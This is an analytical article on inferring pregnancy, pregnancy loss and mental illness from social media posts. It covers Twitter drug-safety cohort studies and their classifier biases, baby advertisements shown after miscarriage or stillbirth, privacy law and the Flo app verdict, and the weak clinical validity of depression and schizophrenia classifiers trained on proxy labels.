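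Pregnancy loss makes the error in the calculated dates far larger. If a woman miscarries at nine weeks, the calculated pregnancy continues for another 31 weeks. A program can correct this only if she tweets about the miscarriage and it recognises the tweet. The dates are therefore least reliable for pregnancies that went wrong, which matter most in a study of drug safety. An outdated pregnancy label makes research calculations wrong, and an advertising system that uses one can send baby products to someone who has just miscarried.

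### From 415,690 users to 257 pregnancies

In *Using Twitter Data for Cohort Studies of Drug Safety in Pregnancy*, Klein (2022) studied beta-blockers by searching 2.75 billion tweets and tracking pregnancies from announcement to outcome. Doctors prescribe these drugs for high blood pressure, heart conditions, migraine and anxiety, and earlier studies disagreed on whether they harm the baby.

| Step | Number left |
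|---|---|
| Users who had announced a pregnancy | 415,690 |
| Users who mentioned a beta-blocker | 2,339 |
| Users who reported taking one | 1,195 |
| Those with a pregnancy the program could date | 334 |
| Their pregnancies | 356 |
| Pregnancies in which they took or may have taken the drug | 257 |

People did much of this work. They read all 5,114 tweets that named a beta-blocker, found that 45.6% reported taking it, and verified the outcomes that the classifiers flagged. Women who took the drug were most often excluded because the program could estimate pregnancy dates for only 28% of them.

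Only 58 of the 257 pregnancies have clear evidence that the woman took the drug while pregnant. The other 199 include women who mentioned the drug before or after pregnancy and gave no sign of having stopped or only just started. The assumption that these women took it during pregnancy is weak, because in the survey that Falci cites, 63% of the women who took medication in pregnancy had changed it in some way. If many of the women in the other 199 pregnancies had stopped, the "exposed" group includes many unexposed women, which would make a harmful drug look safer than it is.

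The researchers verified at least one adverse outcome in 38 pregnancies (14.8%). There were 23 premature births, 12 admissions to intensive care, nine babies with a low birth weight, four with a birth defect and one miscarriage. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether beta-blockers are safe. Klein presents it as a proof of concept and concludes that Twitter could complement other sources.

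### Classifying how a pregnancy ended

The Pennsylvania group trained separate classifiers to find tweets about outcomes. For each classifier, they first ran a keyword search. The second column shows how many of the labelled tweets belonged in the category.

| What the tweet reports | Share of labelled tweets | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The writer's child has a birth defect | 5% | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
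| Miscarriage, stillbirth, premature birth or a similar outcome | up to 46% | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| The writer's child has ADHD, autism, delayed speech or asthma | 31% | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

The birth-defect classifier in *Towards scaling Twitter for digital epidemiology of birth defects* (Klein, Sarker and colleagues, 2019) has the lowest scores of the three, partly because its category is the rarest. Its F1 rose to 0.76 when the researchers artificially balanced the test set. It is also the oldest classifier and uses a support vector machine, while the other two use BERT-style models. Its F1 was only 0.51 on a further category, "possible defect", for tweets that didn't make clear whose child it was or whether the diagnosis was certain.

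The test set had 239 tweets in which a mother reported her child's birth defect, and the classifier labeled 64 of them as mere mentions. Most of these 64 implied the defect without stating it, and many did not contain a phrase such as "my son". One consisted of "My #clubfoot #cutie". Another began "Raising a daughter with down syndrome", which a reader takes to be about the writer's own daughter, although the phrase doesn't specify whose daughter it is.

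In a third, a woman wrote "We were given no options other than termination" and added a hashtag for trisomy 18, a severe chromosomal condition, but never mentioned a child. A program that relies on phrases like "my son has" will find the mother of a living child more easily than a woman who ended a pregnancy after a diagnosis. A few examples can't show how often this happens, but if a drug caused severe defects, some of the worst cases would be the hardest to find.

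For the 2020 miscarriage classifier, annotators read one tweet from each of 8,109 users and found 1,632 women who reported a miscarriage and 119 who reported a stillbirth. One of the main sources of error was reported speech, such as a headline quoting a celebrity about her own loss.

Klein, Gutiérrez Gómez and colleagues (2024), in *Using Longitudinal Twitter Data for Digital Epidemiology of Childhood Health Outcomes*, built the classifier for children's disorders because registries usually stop following a child by its first birthday. It produced 48 false positives and 42 false negatives on 1,947 test tweets. In one false positive, a mother was "pretty sure" that her baby had asthma but had no diagnosis. In one false negative, a woman asked for prayers before a flight with a nonverbal three-year-old but didn't name a disorder. Together with the manual labels, the classifier identified 3,806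 users. A woman who announced a pregnancy on Twitter could therefore be listed years later as the parent of a child with autism or asthma.

### Finding women to compare them with

For comparison, the Pennsylvania group at first used women with no detected tweet about a birth defect, some of whom could have miscarried.

Klein, Gebreyesus and Gonzalez-Hernandez (2019), in *Automatically Identifying Comparator Groups on Twitter for Digital Epidemiology of Pregnancy Outcomes*, instead looked for women who had tweeted that they were at least 37 weeks pregnant and that their baby had a normal birth weight. The researchers required the two tweets to be no more than 50 days apart, to make sure they concerned the same pregnancy. This limit excluded the tweets of one woman who had posted her baby's weight in 2014 and was 39 weeks pregnant in 2016.

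The system identified these women with a precision of 0.947, a recall of 0.920 and an F1 of 0.933. The trained classifier added almost nothing, since a program that accepted every tweet the search patterns found and then applied the same 50-day rule had an F1 of 0.934. Of the tweets the patterns found, 90% were already correct, and the 50-day rule removed most of the remaining errors.

The method also selects women who tweet a lot about their pregnancies. Of the 11,305 users whose tweets matched any of the search patterns, only 853 had posted both kinds of tweet. Women who share both a due date and a birth weight may differ from other women in age, health or how much they write about medicines.

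### Pregnancies that no one announces

In the United States, more than 20% of pregnancies may end in miscarriage. The beta-blocker study found one miscarriage in 257 pregnancies, or 0.4%. Klein suggests that women may wait to announce a pregnancy until miscarriage has become unlikely. Some women may also have miscarried after the announcement and not posted about it, but this could explain only part of the gap. Besides the 38 pregnancies with an adverse outcome, there were 21 that the researchers could not confirm had reached 37 weeks. Even if all 21 had ended in miscarriage, the rate would be only 8.6%.

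This would bias a safety study even if every classifier in it were perfect. Suppose a drug doubles the risk of early miscarriage from 15% to 30%, women announce their pregnancies only after that early period, and 2% of the remaining pregnancies end in loss with or without the drug.

| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancies | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Lost before an announcement | 300 | 150 |
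| Announced | 700 | 850 |
| Lost after the announcement | 14 | 17 |
| True rate of loss | 31.4% | 16.7% |
| Rate among announced pregnancies | 2% | 2% |

A perfect classifier would find all 1,550 announcements and all 31 later losses, and the drug would look harmless. If women who took the drug also announced later than the others, researchers would have fewer weeks in which to observe a loss, and the drug could even appear to protect them. Epidemiologists can correct for different announcement dates by counting each woman only from the week she announced, but this doesn't recover the 450 pregnancies that nobody announced.

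Registries have a similar problem. Golder and colleagues point out that even registries that try to enrol women early do so in the seventh or eighth week, so they can miss harm before then.

Some women announce a pregnancy but don't report how it ended. Klein, O'Connor and Gonzalez-Hernandez (2022), in *Toward Using Twitter Data to Monitor COVID-19 Vaccine Safety in Pregnancy*, found 150 users who had received a vaccine during pregnancy or shortly before it. Sixty of the pregnancies had ended, and the researchers could verify an outcome for 45 of these, including one miscarriage and four premature births. They argue that reporting bias hardly affects these two outcomes, because 39 of the other 40 women had reached at least 37 weeks.

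That calculation omits the 15 pregnancies with no known outcome. With those included, the researchers had evidence of a full-term pregnancy for 39 of 55 women, or 71%. If all 15 had ended in miscarriage, the miscarriage rate would be 27% (16 of 60) instead of 2% (1 of 45). That is an extreme assumption, since some of the women may have stopped tweeting, but it is possible given the data. The evidence on premature birth is stronger in the larger beta-blocker study, where 90% of the women without an adverse outcome had verifiably reached 37 weeks.

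What women leave out of their tweets can also make a safe drug look dangerous. Golder and colleagues compared 196 women who had tweeted about their baby's birth defect with 196 who hadn't. In the first group, 35% mentioned taking medication during pregnancy, versus 17% in the second. After adjustment for age, ethnicity and country, the odds of a birth defect were 2.3 times as high among women who mentioned medication.

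There are good reasons to doubt that the medicines caused the defects. Up to 80% of pregnant women take some medication, so most of the women in both groups who took something probably never tweeted about it. The women in the first group also posted more, averaging 2,903 tweets against 2,582. Among those who mentioned medication, the share who took only drugs classed as probably safe was nearly the same in both groups (62% and 65%). If the drugs had caused the defects, the first group would probably have taken more of the risky ones. A simpler explanation is that women who write openly about a baby's diagnosis also write more about their own health.

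Birth defects were badly undercounted. The 196 women made up 0.44% of the timelines that covered a pregnancy, while about 3% of babies in the general population have a birth defect. At that rate, there should have been around 1,340 women. Missed keywords can account for part of the shortfall, and some women barely mentioned the defect or played it down. Golder and colleagues, whose study the drug company AbbVie funded and helped to design, concluded that Twitter data could not replace registries. They also withheld the names of individual drugs to avoid raising false alarms.

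How early women disclose a pregnancy depends on who is reading. *What social media analyses can tell us about Ghanaian women's concerns* reports that on a subscribers' Facebook page run by a Ghanaian midwife, 43.5% of the 230 members who gave details were in their first trimester. These women had joined for pregnancy advice, which gave them a reason to disclose early that a public Twitter account doesn't offer.

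Inferring early pregnancies that women haven't announced could also fill the gap, but the evidence that this works is poor. Sarsam, Alzahrani and Al-Samarraie (2023), in *Early-stage pregnancy recognition on microblogs*, tried to do so from emotions in tweets, such as fear and joy. They report an accuracy of 91% and an F1 of 100% for the same classifier, which is impossible because an F1 of 100% requires no errors. Their labels also recorded only whether a tweet was about pregnancy, not whether its writer was pregnant.

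### After free access to Twitter ended

The Pennsylvania programme depended on a constant supply of free tweets. In early 2023, its date-finding software was checking about 15,000 tweets a day and finding about 50 new pregnant users. That February, Twitter announced that it would end free access to its data. Rashid and colleagues give the high cost of data from X (formerly Twitter) as one reason for using Reddit.

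Losing access also makes older studies harder to check. Like WEB-RADR, Sarker and colleagues could publish only the identification numbers of their labelled tweets, not the text. Biswas (2025), in *Data Augmentation for Classification of Negative Pregnancy Outcomes in Imbalanced Data*, recovered other labelled tweets with a program that opened each one in a web browser and copied its text.

Biswas had 946 tweets about full-term pregnancies or normal birth weights and only 122 others, so GPT-3.5 wrote paraphrases to enlarge the smaller class. The best F1 was 0.96 for the large class and 0.60 for the small one. Putting every tweet in the large class would already give that class an F1 of about 0.94 on the same mix. The small class also includes happy tweets about other people's babies, such as a new nephew who weighed nine pounds, so its F1 doesn't measure how well the program finds bad outcomes.

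Most of the newer research uses Reddit and addresses different questions. *Reddit After Roe* (2026) used an LLM to sort posts about abortion by the stage the writer had reached. This is a sensible way to handle a condition that changes, because each label only has to be true at the time of the post. Emotions differed between the stages, most clearly fear and relief. *Perceptions and Attitudes Regarding Postpartum Depression on Reddit* (Srivastava, Mawlawi and Nelson, 2026) analysed the themes of comments on a condition that many women hesitate to discuss with a doctor. *GLP-1 receptor agonist for weight loss and fertility* scored the tone of recent posts about weight-loss drugs and fertility. None of these studies follows women from taking a drug to giving birth.

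Anonymous forums may attract women who would stay silent on Twitter. In *Pregnant and using cannabis*, Mellacheruvu, Jackson and colleagues studied a forum where pregnant women discuss cannabis. Some of these women may hide their cannabis use from their doctors for fear of legal consequences. But anonymity makes it harder to link one woman's posts throughout her pregnancy, especially if she uses a new account for sensitive questions.

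Insurance records don't depend on a woman announcing her pregnancy. HealthDay's *New study suggests no major adverse outcomes with early GLP-1 exposure* describes a 2026 analysis of claims from nearly 3,600 women who had taken drugs such as semaglutide. The analysis compared pregnancies in which women continued the drug into the first trimester with those in which they had stopped, and the risks of most outcomes appeared similar. In one of the groups, 29.7% of pregnancies did not end in a live birth. That is far more than the one loss in 257 among women on beta-blockers, although the category is wider than miscarriage and the women differ. In claims data, though, a filled prescription doesn't prove that a woman took the drug, and medicines bought over the counter don't appear at all, which was one reason for turning to Twitter.

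## What happens to people when a pregnancy is inferred wrongly

When a researcher wrongly labels a Twitter user as pregnant, the dataset gets slightly worse and the woman will probably never find out, but an advertiser who makes the same mistake shows her advertisements for prams. The best-documented cases concern women who had been pregnant and kept seeing baby advertisements after a miscarriage or stillbirth.

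### Gillian Brockell's letter

In December 2018 Gillian Brockell, a video editor at The Washington Post, published an open letter to technology companies after her son was stillborn. She argued that companies smart enough to detect a pregnancy should also be able to tell when the baby has died (Ritschel, 2018, *Woman writes open letter to tech companies about advertising*).

Brockell listed the signs of pregnancy she had given tech companies, including Instagram hashtags, clicks on maternity-wear ads and an Amazon registry with her due date. But she had also searched for "baby not moving", stopped posting for three days, and then announced the death in a post using the word "stillborn". She wrote that after she hid baby ads as not relevant to her, she began to see ads for nursing bras, as if the baby had arrived. She was guessing why the ads changed, since users can't see why a system picked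 a particular ad.

Rob Goldman, then Facebook's vice president for advertising, apologised. According to *How to stop pregnancy ads following you after a loss*, by the charity Tommy's, Facebook had a setting for hiding ads about parenting. Goldman admitted it still needed improvement. To use it, bereaved parents also had to know it existed and look for it.

These advertising systems used clicks, searches and purchases as well as text, so their failures don't show how often a program that reads only posts will be wrong. But such a program shares two of their problems, because any pregnancy label goes out of date and a pregnancy usually leaves far more traces than its loss. A woman may post about being pregnant for months and write about a miscarriage once, or never. The Pennsylvania group's classifier, trained on miscarriages, stillbirths and similar outcomes, had a recall of 0.89, so a text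 classifier might well have detected Brockell's announcement, but it could not detect a loss that a woman never mentioned online.

A much older case, from the American retailer Target, involved purchases alone. In a 2012 article for The New York Times Magazine, Charles Duhigg described how a Target statistician, Andrew Pole, had used purchases of about 25 products to give shoppers a pregnancy score and estimate their due dates. Pole spoke on the record, so the existence of the score is well documented, but Target never published how often it was right. In the article's famous anecdote, which came from an unnamed employee, a father complained that Target was sending his teenage daughter coupons for baby clothes, and later apologised because she turned out to be pregnant. Even if this happened as told, it does not show that the score was accurate, because a shop that sends baby coupons to enough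 people will eventually reach a pregnant teenager.

### How often the ads continue

No published study seems to have measured how often people who lose a pregnancy keep seeing baby ads, or for how long. Golpayegani (2021), in *Pregnancy loss and unethical algorithms*, noted that there was no specific research on how algorithms should respond to a loss.

The nearest figure comes from a 2018 poll of 1,116 women. Tommy's *Together for change* reports that 57% were upset to be targeted by online pregnancy adverts after a loss. The figure doesn't include women who saw such ads without being upset, or show how many ads anyone saw. A fifth of the respondents had had a stillbirth, which is far rarer than a miscarriage. Women with late losses had more time to search, shop and post while pregnant, so they may have seen more baby ads than women with earlier losses.

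Individual accounts at least show that the ads can persist. The BBC's *The women taking Meta to task after their baby loss* describes Hayley Dawe, who filmed her Facebook feed after losing twins and recorded four pregnancy ads in just over 20 seconds. She marked some of them as spam but was still seeing pregnancy ads three weeks later. In HuffPost UK's *This Is What It's Like To Be Targeted By Baby Ads*, a woman called Melissa repeatedly searched Google for "miscarriage", hoping Facebook would notice. The ads became less frequent after a few weeks, though that might have happened anyway.

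### Whether the controls work

Technology companies have since added more ad controls. Popular Science's *Facebook is making a big change in how it serves ads* reports that Meta, Facebook's parent company, would stop letting advertisers select people by interests related to health and other sensitive topics, starting in January 2022. In April 2022, Google extended its ad controls to pregnancy and parenting. Business Report (2022) noted that these probably limit only which ads appear, not what data Google collects. Google warns that the setting works only on its own services while the user is signed in, and that searches still influence ads. A woman who looks up when she can safely try for another baby could therefore see pregnancy ads beside the answer.

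In *Why am I Still Seeing This*, Castleman and Korolova (2024) tested Facebook's "See less" button in a randomised experiment. They recruited 110 parents of young children and collected the ads in their feeds in three rounds about a week apart. In the second round, 46 of the parents chose "See less" for parenting, while the others changed nothing. The button did not significantly reduce the number of parenting ads. It also worked less well for some users whose age and sex made them more likely to be interested in the topic.

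The experiment could have missed a moderate effect. In the first round, 62 of the parents saw no parenting ads, so there was little for the button to reduce. The researchers then sent them to baby-product websites to trigger such ads. The participants were also parents rather than bereaved people. Still, someone who has just lost a baby has probably visited the same kind of website, and Facebook had promised fewer parenting ads to anyone who pressed the button.

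Castleman and Korolova suspect the cause is a change in how Meta selects ads. Advertisers used to choose an audience by naming interests, and choosing "See less" for an interest removed a user from its audience. Now advertisers can leave the choice to an AI system that uses browsing, past purchases and the behaviour of similar people to predict who will respond. Such a system can show pram ads to a woman without storing a label that she is pregnant, so she has no label to switch off. The experiment didn't compare the old method with the new one, so this remains a hypothesis.

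Dawe looked through the topics that Facebook lets users avoid and found wrestling, chocolate and board games, but not pregnancy. Arturo Bejar, a former senior manager at Meta, told the BBC that the button for marking ads as spam "was not connected to anything". He left in 2021, so the button may have changed since. Meta replied that its systems "aren't perfect" and that it was still improving them.

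### False, outdated and missing labels

Talia Shadwell, a British journalist who wasn't pregnant, wrote that she forgot to log a period in a tracking app and then saw a week of maternity ads on other platforms. She couldn't prove that the app was the cause. The ads mostly unsettled her, but they could be much more painful for someone in fertility treatment, whose searches can easily resemble those of a pregnant woman.

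A false label can also be dangerous if the wrong people learn of it. *Does Facebook Use Sensitive Data for Advertising Purposes?* (2019) found that Facebook had assigned the ad interest "Homosexuality" to 540,000 users in one country, about 2% of its users there, and urged the company to stop using it wherever homosexuality is illegal. Facebook can assign such a label to someone just for clicking on a related ad, so some of these people were presumably not gay. The paper warned of what exposure could do but did not report that anyone had been harmed.

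The harm from labels that were correct until the pregnancy ended is much better documented. Besides the accounts of women who saw ads, the evidence includes interviews, described by the University of Michigan School of Information, with women who had recently lost a pregnancy. One could not stop her app from comparing her baby to a piece of fruit each week. Sammi Claxon, who had five miscarriages, told the BBC that she left social media to protect her mental health. Dawe stayed because she had found other women there who had lost babies. Golpayegani notes that women are at high risk of depression after a loss, but nobody seems to have measured how much the ads add to that risk.

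When a program misses a pregnancy, the woman may not get help she needs. If pharmacy software relied on inferred pregnancies, for example, it could fail to warn a pregnant woman about isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects. For labels inferred from posts or purchases, this risk is hypothetical, with no known case. Asking the woman directly is a better safeguard than improving the classifier.

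### When a correct label reaches the wrong people

Tanya O'Carroll saw baby ads on Facebook in 2017 before she had told people in her private life that she was pregnant. Anyone who saw her screen could have guessed. Jagdagdorj and Bauer (2023) found that visits to abortion-related websites led to more health and pregnancy ads afterwards, which could expose someone who shares a computer. But they studied the ads and did not report any relative finding out this way. Apart from the Target anecdote, well-documented examples are hard to find.

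Evidence about employers is also indirect. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that employers could pay the pregnancy app Ovia for combined figures about their workers. In a small company with one pregnant employee, those figures might identify her. An employer could act on a false label as readily as a true one, but there is no known case of an employer punishing a worker because of an inferred pregnancy.

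Being wrongly identified as pregnant became riskier in June 2022, when the US Supreme Court ended the federal right to abortion in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. It emerged that summer that police in Nebraska had used a warrant to obtain Facebook messages in which a mother and her 17-year-old daughter discussed abortion pills. The mother was later sentenced to two years in prison. The abortion took place before the ruling, though people often cite the case as a consequence of it. The police read the messages themselves and didn't need a classifier.

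In 2024 Senator Ron Wyden reported that an anti-abortion group had used location data from a company called Near Intelligence to send ads to people who had visited any of about 600 Planned Parenthood clinics. Some of those people would have been there for contraception, a cancer test or work. No publicly known prosecution so far, including the Nebraska case, appears to rest on a pregnancy or abortion that a program inferred. The risk is real, though, because police can demand stored labels just as they can demand stored messages.

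### Should companies try to detect a loss?

One response to Brockell's complaint would be to train systems to recognise a loss as well as a pregnancy. Suppose a company has labelled 1,000 women as pregnant and 100 of them have since lost the pregnancy. A loss detector with a recall of 90% and a specificity of 95% would flag 90 of those 100, along with 45 of the 900 women who are still pregnant.

If the company only stops showing baby ads, the 45 mistakes hardly matter. Some pregnant women will miss an offer on prams, and the company will lose a few sales. It could reasonably lower the threshold and accept many more false positives to identify the remaining ten women. But if it stores "pregnancy loss" in their profiles, it holds a false and painful record about 45 women and a true one about 90. The true record could be worse for the women it describes where abortion is illegal, since an investigator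 may suspect that a miscarriage was an abortion.

Pausing the ads without recording why would be safer, as would letting pregnancy labels expire after a few weeks unless new evidence renews them. Neither requires the company to work out what happened to the pregnancy. If a system predicts clicks without storing a label, the company would have to block the whole category of ads for that user.

### What European law covers

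Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), companies may not process special categories of personal data, which include data on health and sexual orientation, without explicit consent or another ground listed in the regulation. In case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, the EU Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law that would have required the name of an official's partner to be published online. Readers can often deduce someone's sexual orientation from their partner's name. The Court held that data that reveal sensitive information indirectly have the same protection.

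Later rulings dealt with uncertain and wrong inferences. In C-252/21, a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the Court held that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. In C-21/23 (2024), it held that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even when the customer might be buying them for someone else. The Court's adviser, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, had recommended the opposite because he considered conclusions from such orders too hypothetical. None of these cases involved a pregnancy classifier, but by the same reasoning a company cannot escape the rules by arguing that its pregnancy label was a guess or was wrong.

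The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and it lets people have errors corrected. A company that uses an old estimate to choose today's ads has a weak defence if it argues that "70% likely to be pregnant" was an accurate probability when it was made. In practice, a woman can't contest a label she doesn't know about. She may also prefer to have the label erased rather than corrected, because changing "pregnant" to "no longer pregnant" records the loss.

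UK law also lets people object to the use of their data for direct marketing, and O'Carroll relied on this right. Meta argued that its ads weren't direct marketing because it aimed them at groups of at least 100 people. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's privacy regulator, disagreed. In March 2025 Meta settled and agreed to stop using O'Carroll's personal data to target ads at her. O'Carroll says more than 10,000 others have since objected, but a settlement doesn't oblige Meta to treat them the same way. Meta has also introduced an ad-free subscription for UK users, from £2.99 a month. Dawe asked why she should have to pay when the existing settings didn't seem to work.

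### Washington State's law

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, and its main medical privacy law covers clinics and insurers but usually not apps or shops. Washington State passed the My Health My Data Act in 2023, partly to fill that gap after *Dobbs*. The act requires companies to get consent before they collect or share health data beyond what a requested service needs. Its definition of health data expressly includes health information that a company infers from non-health data, including by machine learning. The state attorney general's guidance gives the example of a retailer's pregnancy prediction score, evidently referring to Target.

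Under Washington's My Health My Data Act, the definition of consumer health data depends on whether a company uses the data to link a person to a health condition, so it probably covers an incorrect pregnancy score too. People in Washington can demand access to their health data, have it deleted, and sue over violations. The act gives them no right to correct the data, but this matters little for a false pregnancy label because they can have the label deleted.

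### The verdict over the Flo app

The largest American case about pregnancy data concerned answers that users gave an app, not a classifier's inferences. Flo, a period-tracking app, asked new users whether they wanted to get pregnant and when their last period had started. Later versions also let them answer "I'm pregnant". The app contained analytics software from Meta and Google, through which both companies received users' answers. Flo had promised to keep such information confidential.

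Users sued in 2021. Google settled before the trial and Flo during it, without admitting wrongdoing, which left Meta as the only remaining defendant. On 1 August 2025, the jury unanimously found that Meta had broken a California law against eavesdropping on or recording confidential communications without consent. Meta denied the claims and pointed out that its terms prohibit developers from sending it health information. Judge James Donato of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial (*Amended Order re Post-Trial Motions*, 2025).

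Medical privacy law can be hard to apply to an app. The users also accused Flo of violating California's medical confidentiality law. During the trial, Donato told them they seemed to have "an insurmountable problem", because the evidence didn't match that law's definitions of a patient, a health care provider or medical information. Flo settled before he ruled on that claim. The eavesdropping law was easier to apply because it concerns how a company obtains information, but for the same reason, the verdict offers little help against a company that guesses a pregnancy from its own sales records.

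The damages are still partly in dispute. The users want $5,000 each from Meta, the amount the law sets per violation. Courthouse News' *Menstrual app privacy suit nears $56 million payday* puts the class at an estimated 1.4 to 1.6 million Californians, which would mean $7 to $8 billion. Meta was preparing an appeal by September 2025 (Grande, 2025, *Meta Set To Appeal Flo Privacy Verdict As Users Seek Billions*). In August 2026, *Meta's litigation bill mounts; next legal hit could reach $6 billion* (Dinzeo and Swift, 2026) still described the damages as a potential bill.

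The settlements with Google, Flo and an analytics company called Flurry total $59.5 million. At a hearing in October 2026, Judge Donato said he would give them final approval but cut the lawyers' fee request by 5%, as Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal* reports. The lawyers had expected users who file a claim to receive an average of $25 to $96, assuming that only 6% of the 12 to 13 million people in the nationwide class would claim, a rate Donato called a "failure".

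### The cost to research

If protection covers everything from which a program could infer a health condition, it includes shopping receipts, search histories and ordinary posts, all of which can reveal a pregnancy. The Pennsylvania group could hardly have asked 415,690 Twitter users for consent, and those who agreed would probably have differed from those who refused. Women who had lost a pregnancy might be among the least willing to reply, which would make the study's bias worse. Researchers who want to measure how long baby ads continue after a loss must also first find out who has had one.

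This objection is weaker because neither law requires consent for every inference. The GDPR allows research with sensitive data under safeguards, where EU or national law provides for it. Washington's act exempts research in the public interest if an independent ethics board oversees it and finds the privacy safeguards reasonable. Some obstacles remain, because national rules in Europe differ and a company that holds useful posts may refuse to share them rather than risk a lawsuit. European science academies complained in 2021 that the GDPR was obstructing research, but they were objecting to limits on sending health data outside Europe, not on inferring it from posts.

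The clearest obstacle to the pregnancy studies on Twitter so far has been the end of free access to the data, which was a commercial rather than a legal decision.

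## Depression classifiers tested on real patients and across racial groups

Depression is harder to verify than the outcome of a pregnancy, because a diagnosis requires a clinical interview or at least a questionnaire, and researchers who download strangers' posts have neither. Most have therefore trained their classifiers on a proxy label, a stand-in for the true condition. The most common proxy is a post saying something like "I was diagnosed with depression".

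### Labelling people from what they post

The 2015 CLPsych Shared Task, a research competition on language and mental health, used a dataset of this kind. The dataset's creators searched Twitter for announcements of a depression diagnosis, and experts read the matches to remove those that weren't genuine. The final dataset had 477 people who had announced a diagnosis and 872 controls, random Twitter users of similar estimated age and gender. Harrigian and Dredze (2022), in *Then and Now*, call it one of the field's most widely used datasets and note that later projects copied its method for other platforms and languages.

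Labeling posts by the forum they appear in takes less work. The classifier in *Mental Health Pandemic during the COVID-19 Outbreak* (2022) was trained on 42,614 posts from the Reddit forum r/depression, all labeled as related to depression, and the same number from r/NoStupidQuestions, all labeled as unrelated. But someone posting in r/depression may be asking how to help a sister, and a model could probably do well on this data just by distinguishing questions from personal stories.

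It is also uncertain whether the controls are healthy, since randomly chosen users may have mental disorders, as *Semantic Characteristics of Schizophrenic Speech* (2019) points out. This hardly matters for a rare illness, but depression is common. In UK Biobank, a large British health study, 23.7% of participants met the criteria for having had depression at some point in their lives, according to *Ability to detect depression in ethnic minority groups*. If the 872 Twitter controls resembled them, about 200 would have a history of depression.

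### Fans, horoscopes and old diagnoses

People who announce a diagnosis on Twitter differ from random users in ways other than mental health. Harrigian and Dredze found unusually many fan accounts for Harry Styles and Demi Lovato in the depression group, because fans had been discussing the mental health of young celebrities. The control group had unusually many daily horoscopes. A classifier trained on these tweets could learn to treat a horoscope as evidence against depression.

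The researchers filtered out such tweets, along with any that mentioned a diagnosis or mental health directly. A simple model based on word frequencies then had an AUC of 0.71, where 0.5 is chance.

A diagnosis also goes out of date, as a pregnancy label does, though less predictably. Harrigian and Dredze collected newer tweets from the same users and trained a separate model on each of three periods. The AUC was 0.71 for 2012–2015, when people had announced their diagnoses, 0.66 for 2015–2018 and 0.68 for 2018–2021. The drop was surprisingly small, since some of these people had presumably recovered. The researchers wondered whether something other than depression explained the scores, and they found further evidence that personality biases datasets of this kind. The models may partly detect the habits of people who disclose a diagnosis, which can easily outlast an episode of depression.

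### Proxy labels tested on patients with schizophrenia

To find out whether proxy labels work, someone has to test the resulting models on people whose diagnosis is known. Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, did this for schizophrenia, a psychotic illness. They built three Twitter datasets from labels that earlier studies had used:

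- 861 followers of a support organisation for people with schizophrenia and their carers, all of whom counted as having the illness
- 412 users who wrote that they had a diagnosis
- 153 users whose announcement two psychiatrists judged genuine after reading it alongside 20 neighbouring posts

Each dataset had its own controls, random Twitter users with similar numbers of posts and followers. The researchers trained a fourth model on the social media archives of 68 patients with a clinical diagnosis and 46 healthy volunteers whom clinicians had screened. They then tested all four models on the same 29 people (20 patients and nine healthy controls), whose archives they had held out of training.

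| Training label | AUC, own data | AUC, 29 people | F1, 29 people | Patients flagged | Controls flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a support organisation | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 2 of 20 | 5 of 9 |
| Announced a diagnosis | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 12 of 20 | 7 of 9 |
| Announcement judged genuine | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 15 of 20 | 8 of 9 |
| Clinical diagnosis | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 of 20 | 1 of 9 |

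The model trained to identify followers of a support organisation scored best on its own data and worst on patients. These followers include carers, clinicians and charities, who are easy to tell from random users because they talk about mental health. The words that counted most towards schizophrenia in that model were "mental health", "help" and "illness", while "i'm" and swear words counted against it. The patients seldom wrote about mental health, and at least one of them swore a lot. The model also flagged a healthy volunteer who had joked about being "mentally ill" for using a phone in day mode.

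The F1 scores overstate how well the other two proxy models work. A program that labeled all 29 people as patients would score 0.82, because 20 of them were. The model trained on announcements that psychiatrists had approved came close to doing that, labeling eight of the nine healthy people as patients.

The AUCs are imprecise because the test included so few people. A model that guessed at random would score between about 0.27 and 0.73 in 95% of such tests, so the scores of 0.38 and 0.51 are no evidence of skill, and the difference between them may be due to chance. The score of 0.20 is harder to explain by chance, and that model seems to have learned something that is less common in patients than in healthy people.

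The comparison is also flawed because the proxy datasets came entirely from Twitter, while 99% of the posts by patients and healthy volunteers came from Facebook, where the patients' accounts were mostly private. Ernala and colleagues argued that the language on the two platforms was equivalent, citing a similarity score of 0.98 for patients and 0.84 for controls. But elsewhere in the paper they treat a score of 0.907 on a related measure as a sign that the followers' tweets differed from the patients' posts, which makes 0.84 weak evidence of equivalence. The fourth model also had the advantage of training data from the same recruitment as the test data. The difference in platform probably explains some of the gap between the models, though it can't easily explain why words like "stigma" counted as signs of schizophrenia.

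These scores don't measure how accurate a depression model would be, but the problem with the labels also applies to depression because it doesn't depend on the illness. Depression researchers have labelled people using the same announcements and forum memberships, which include advocates and carers and miss patients who post about other things, such as their holidays.

### From one dataset to another

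Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020), in *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, trained depression classifiers on some platforms and tested them on others. They report a substantial loss of performance and confounding factors that can make a classifier look better than it is. *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires* (2022) describes poor transfer even between similar Reddit datasets, where models such as BERT can learn shortcuts from how each dataset was put together. It proposes tying a model's decisions to the symptoms on a clinical questionnaire.

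For recent figures, Pall and Yadav (2026), in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, trained four BERT-style models on 35,556 posts labelled as normal, depression, anxiety or stress. Leaving out a model that had already learned from the Reddit test data, the results were:

| | AUC | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out posts from the same collection | 0.98–0.99 | 0.86–0.88 |
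| Reddit comments | 0.64–0.69 | 0.30–0.33 |
| Tweets | 0.60–0.61 | 0.28–0.32 |

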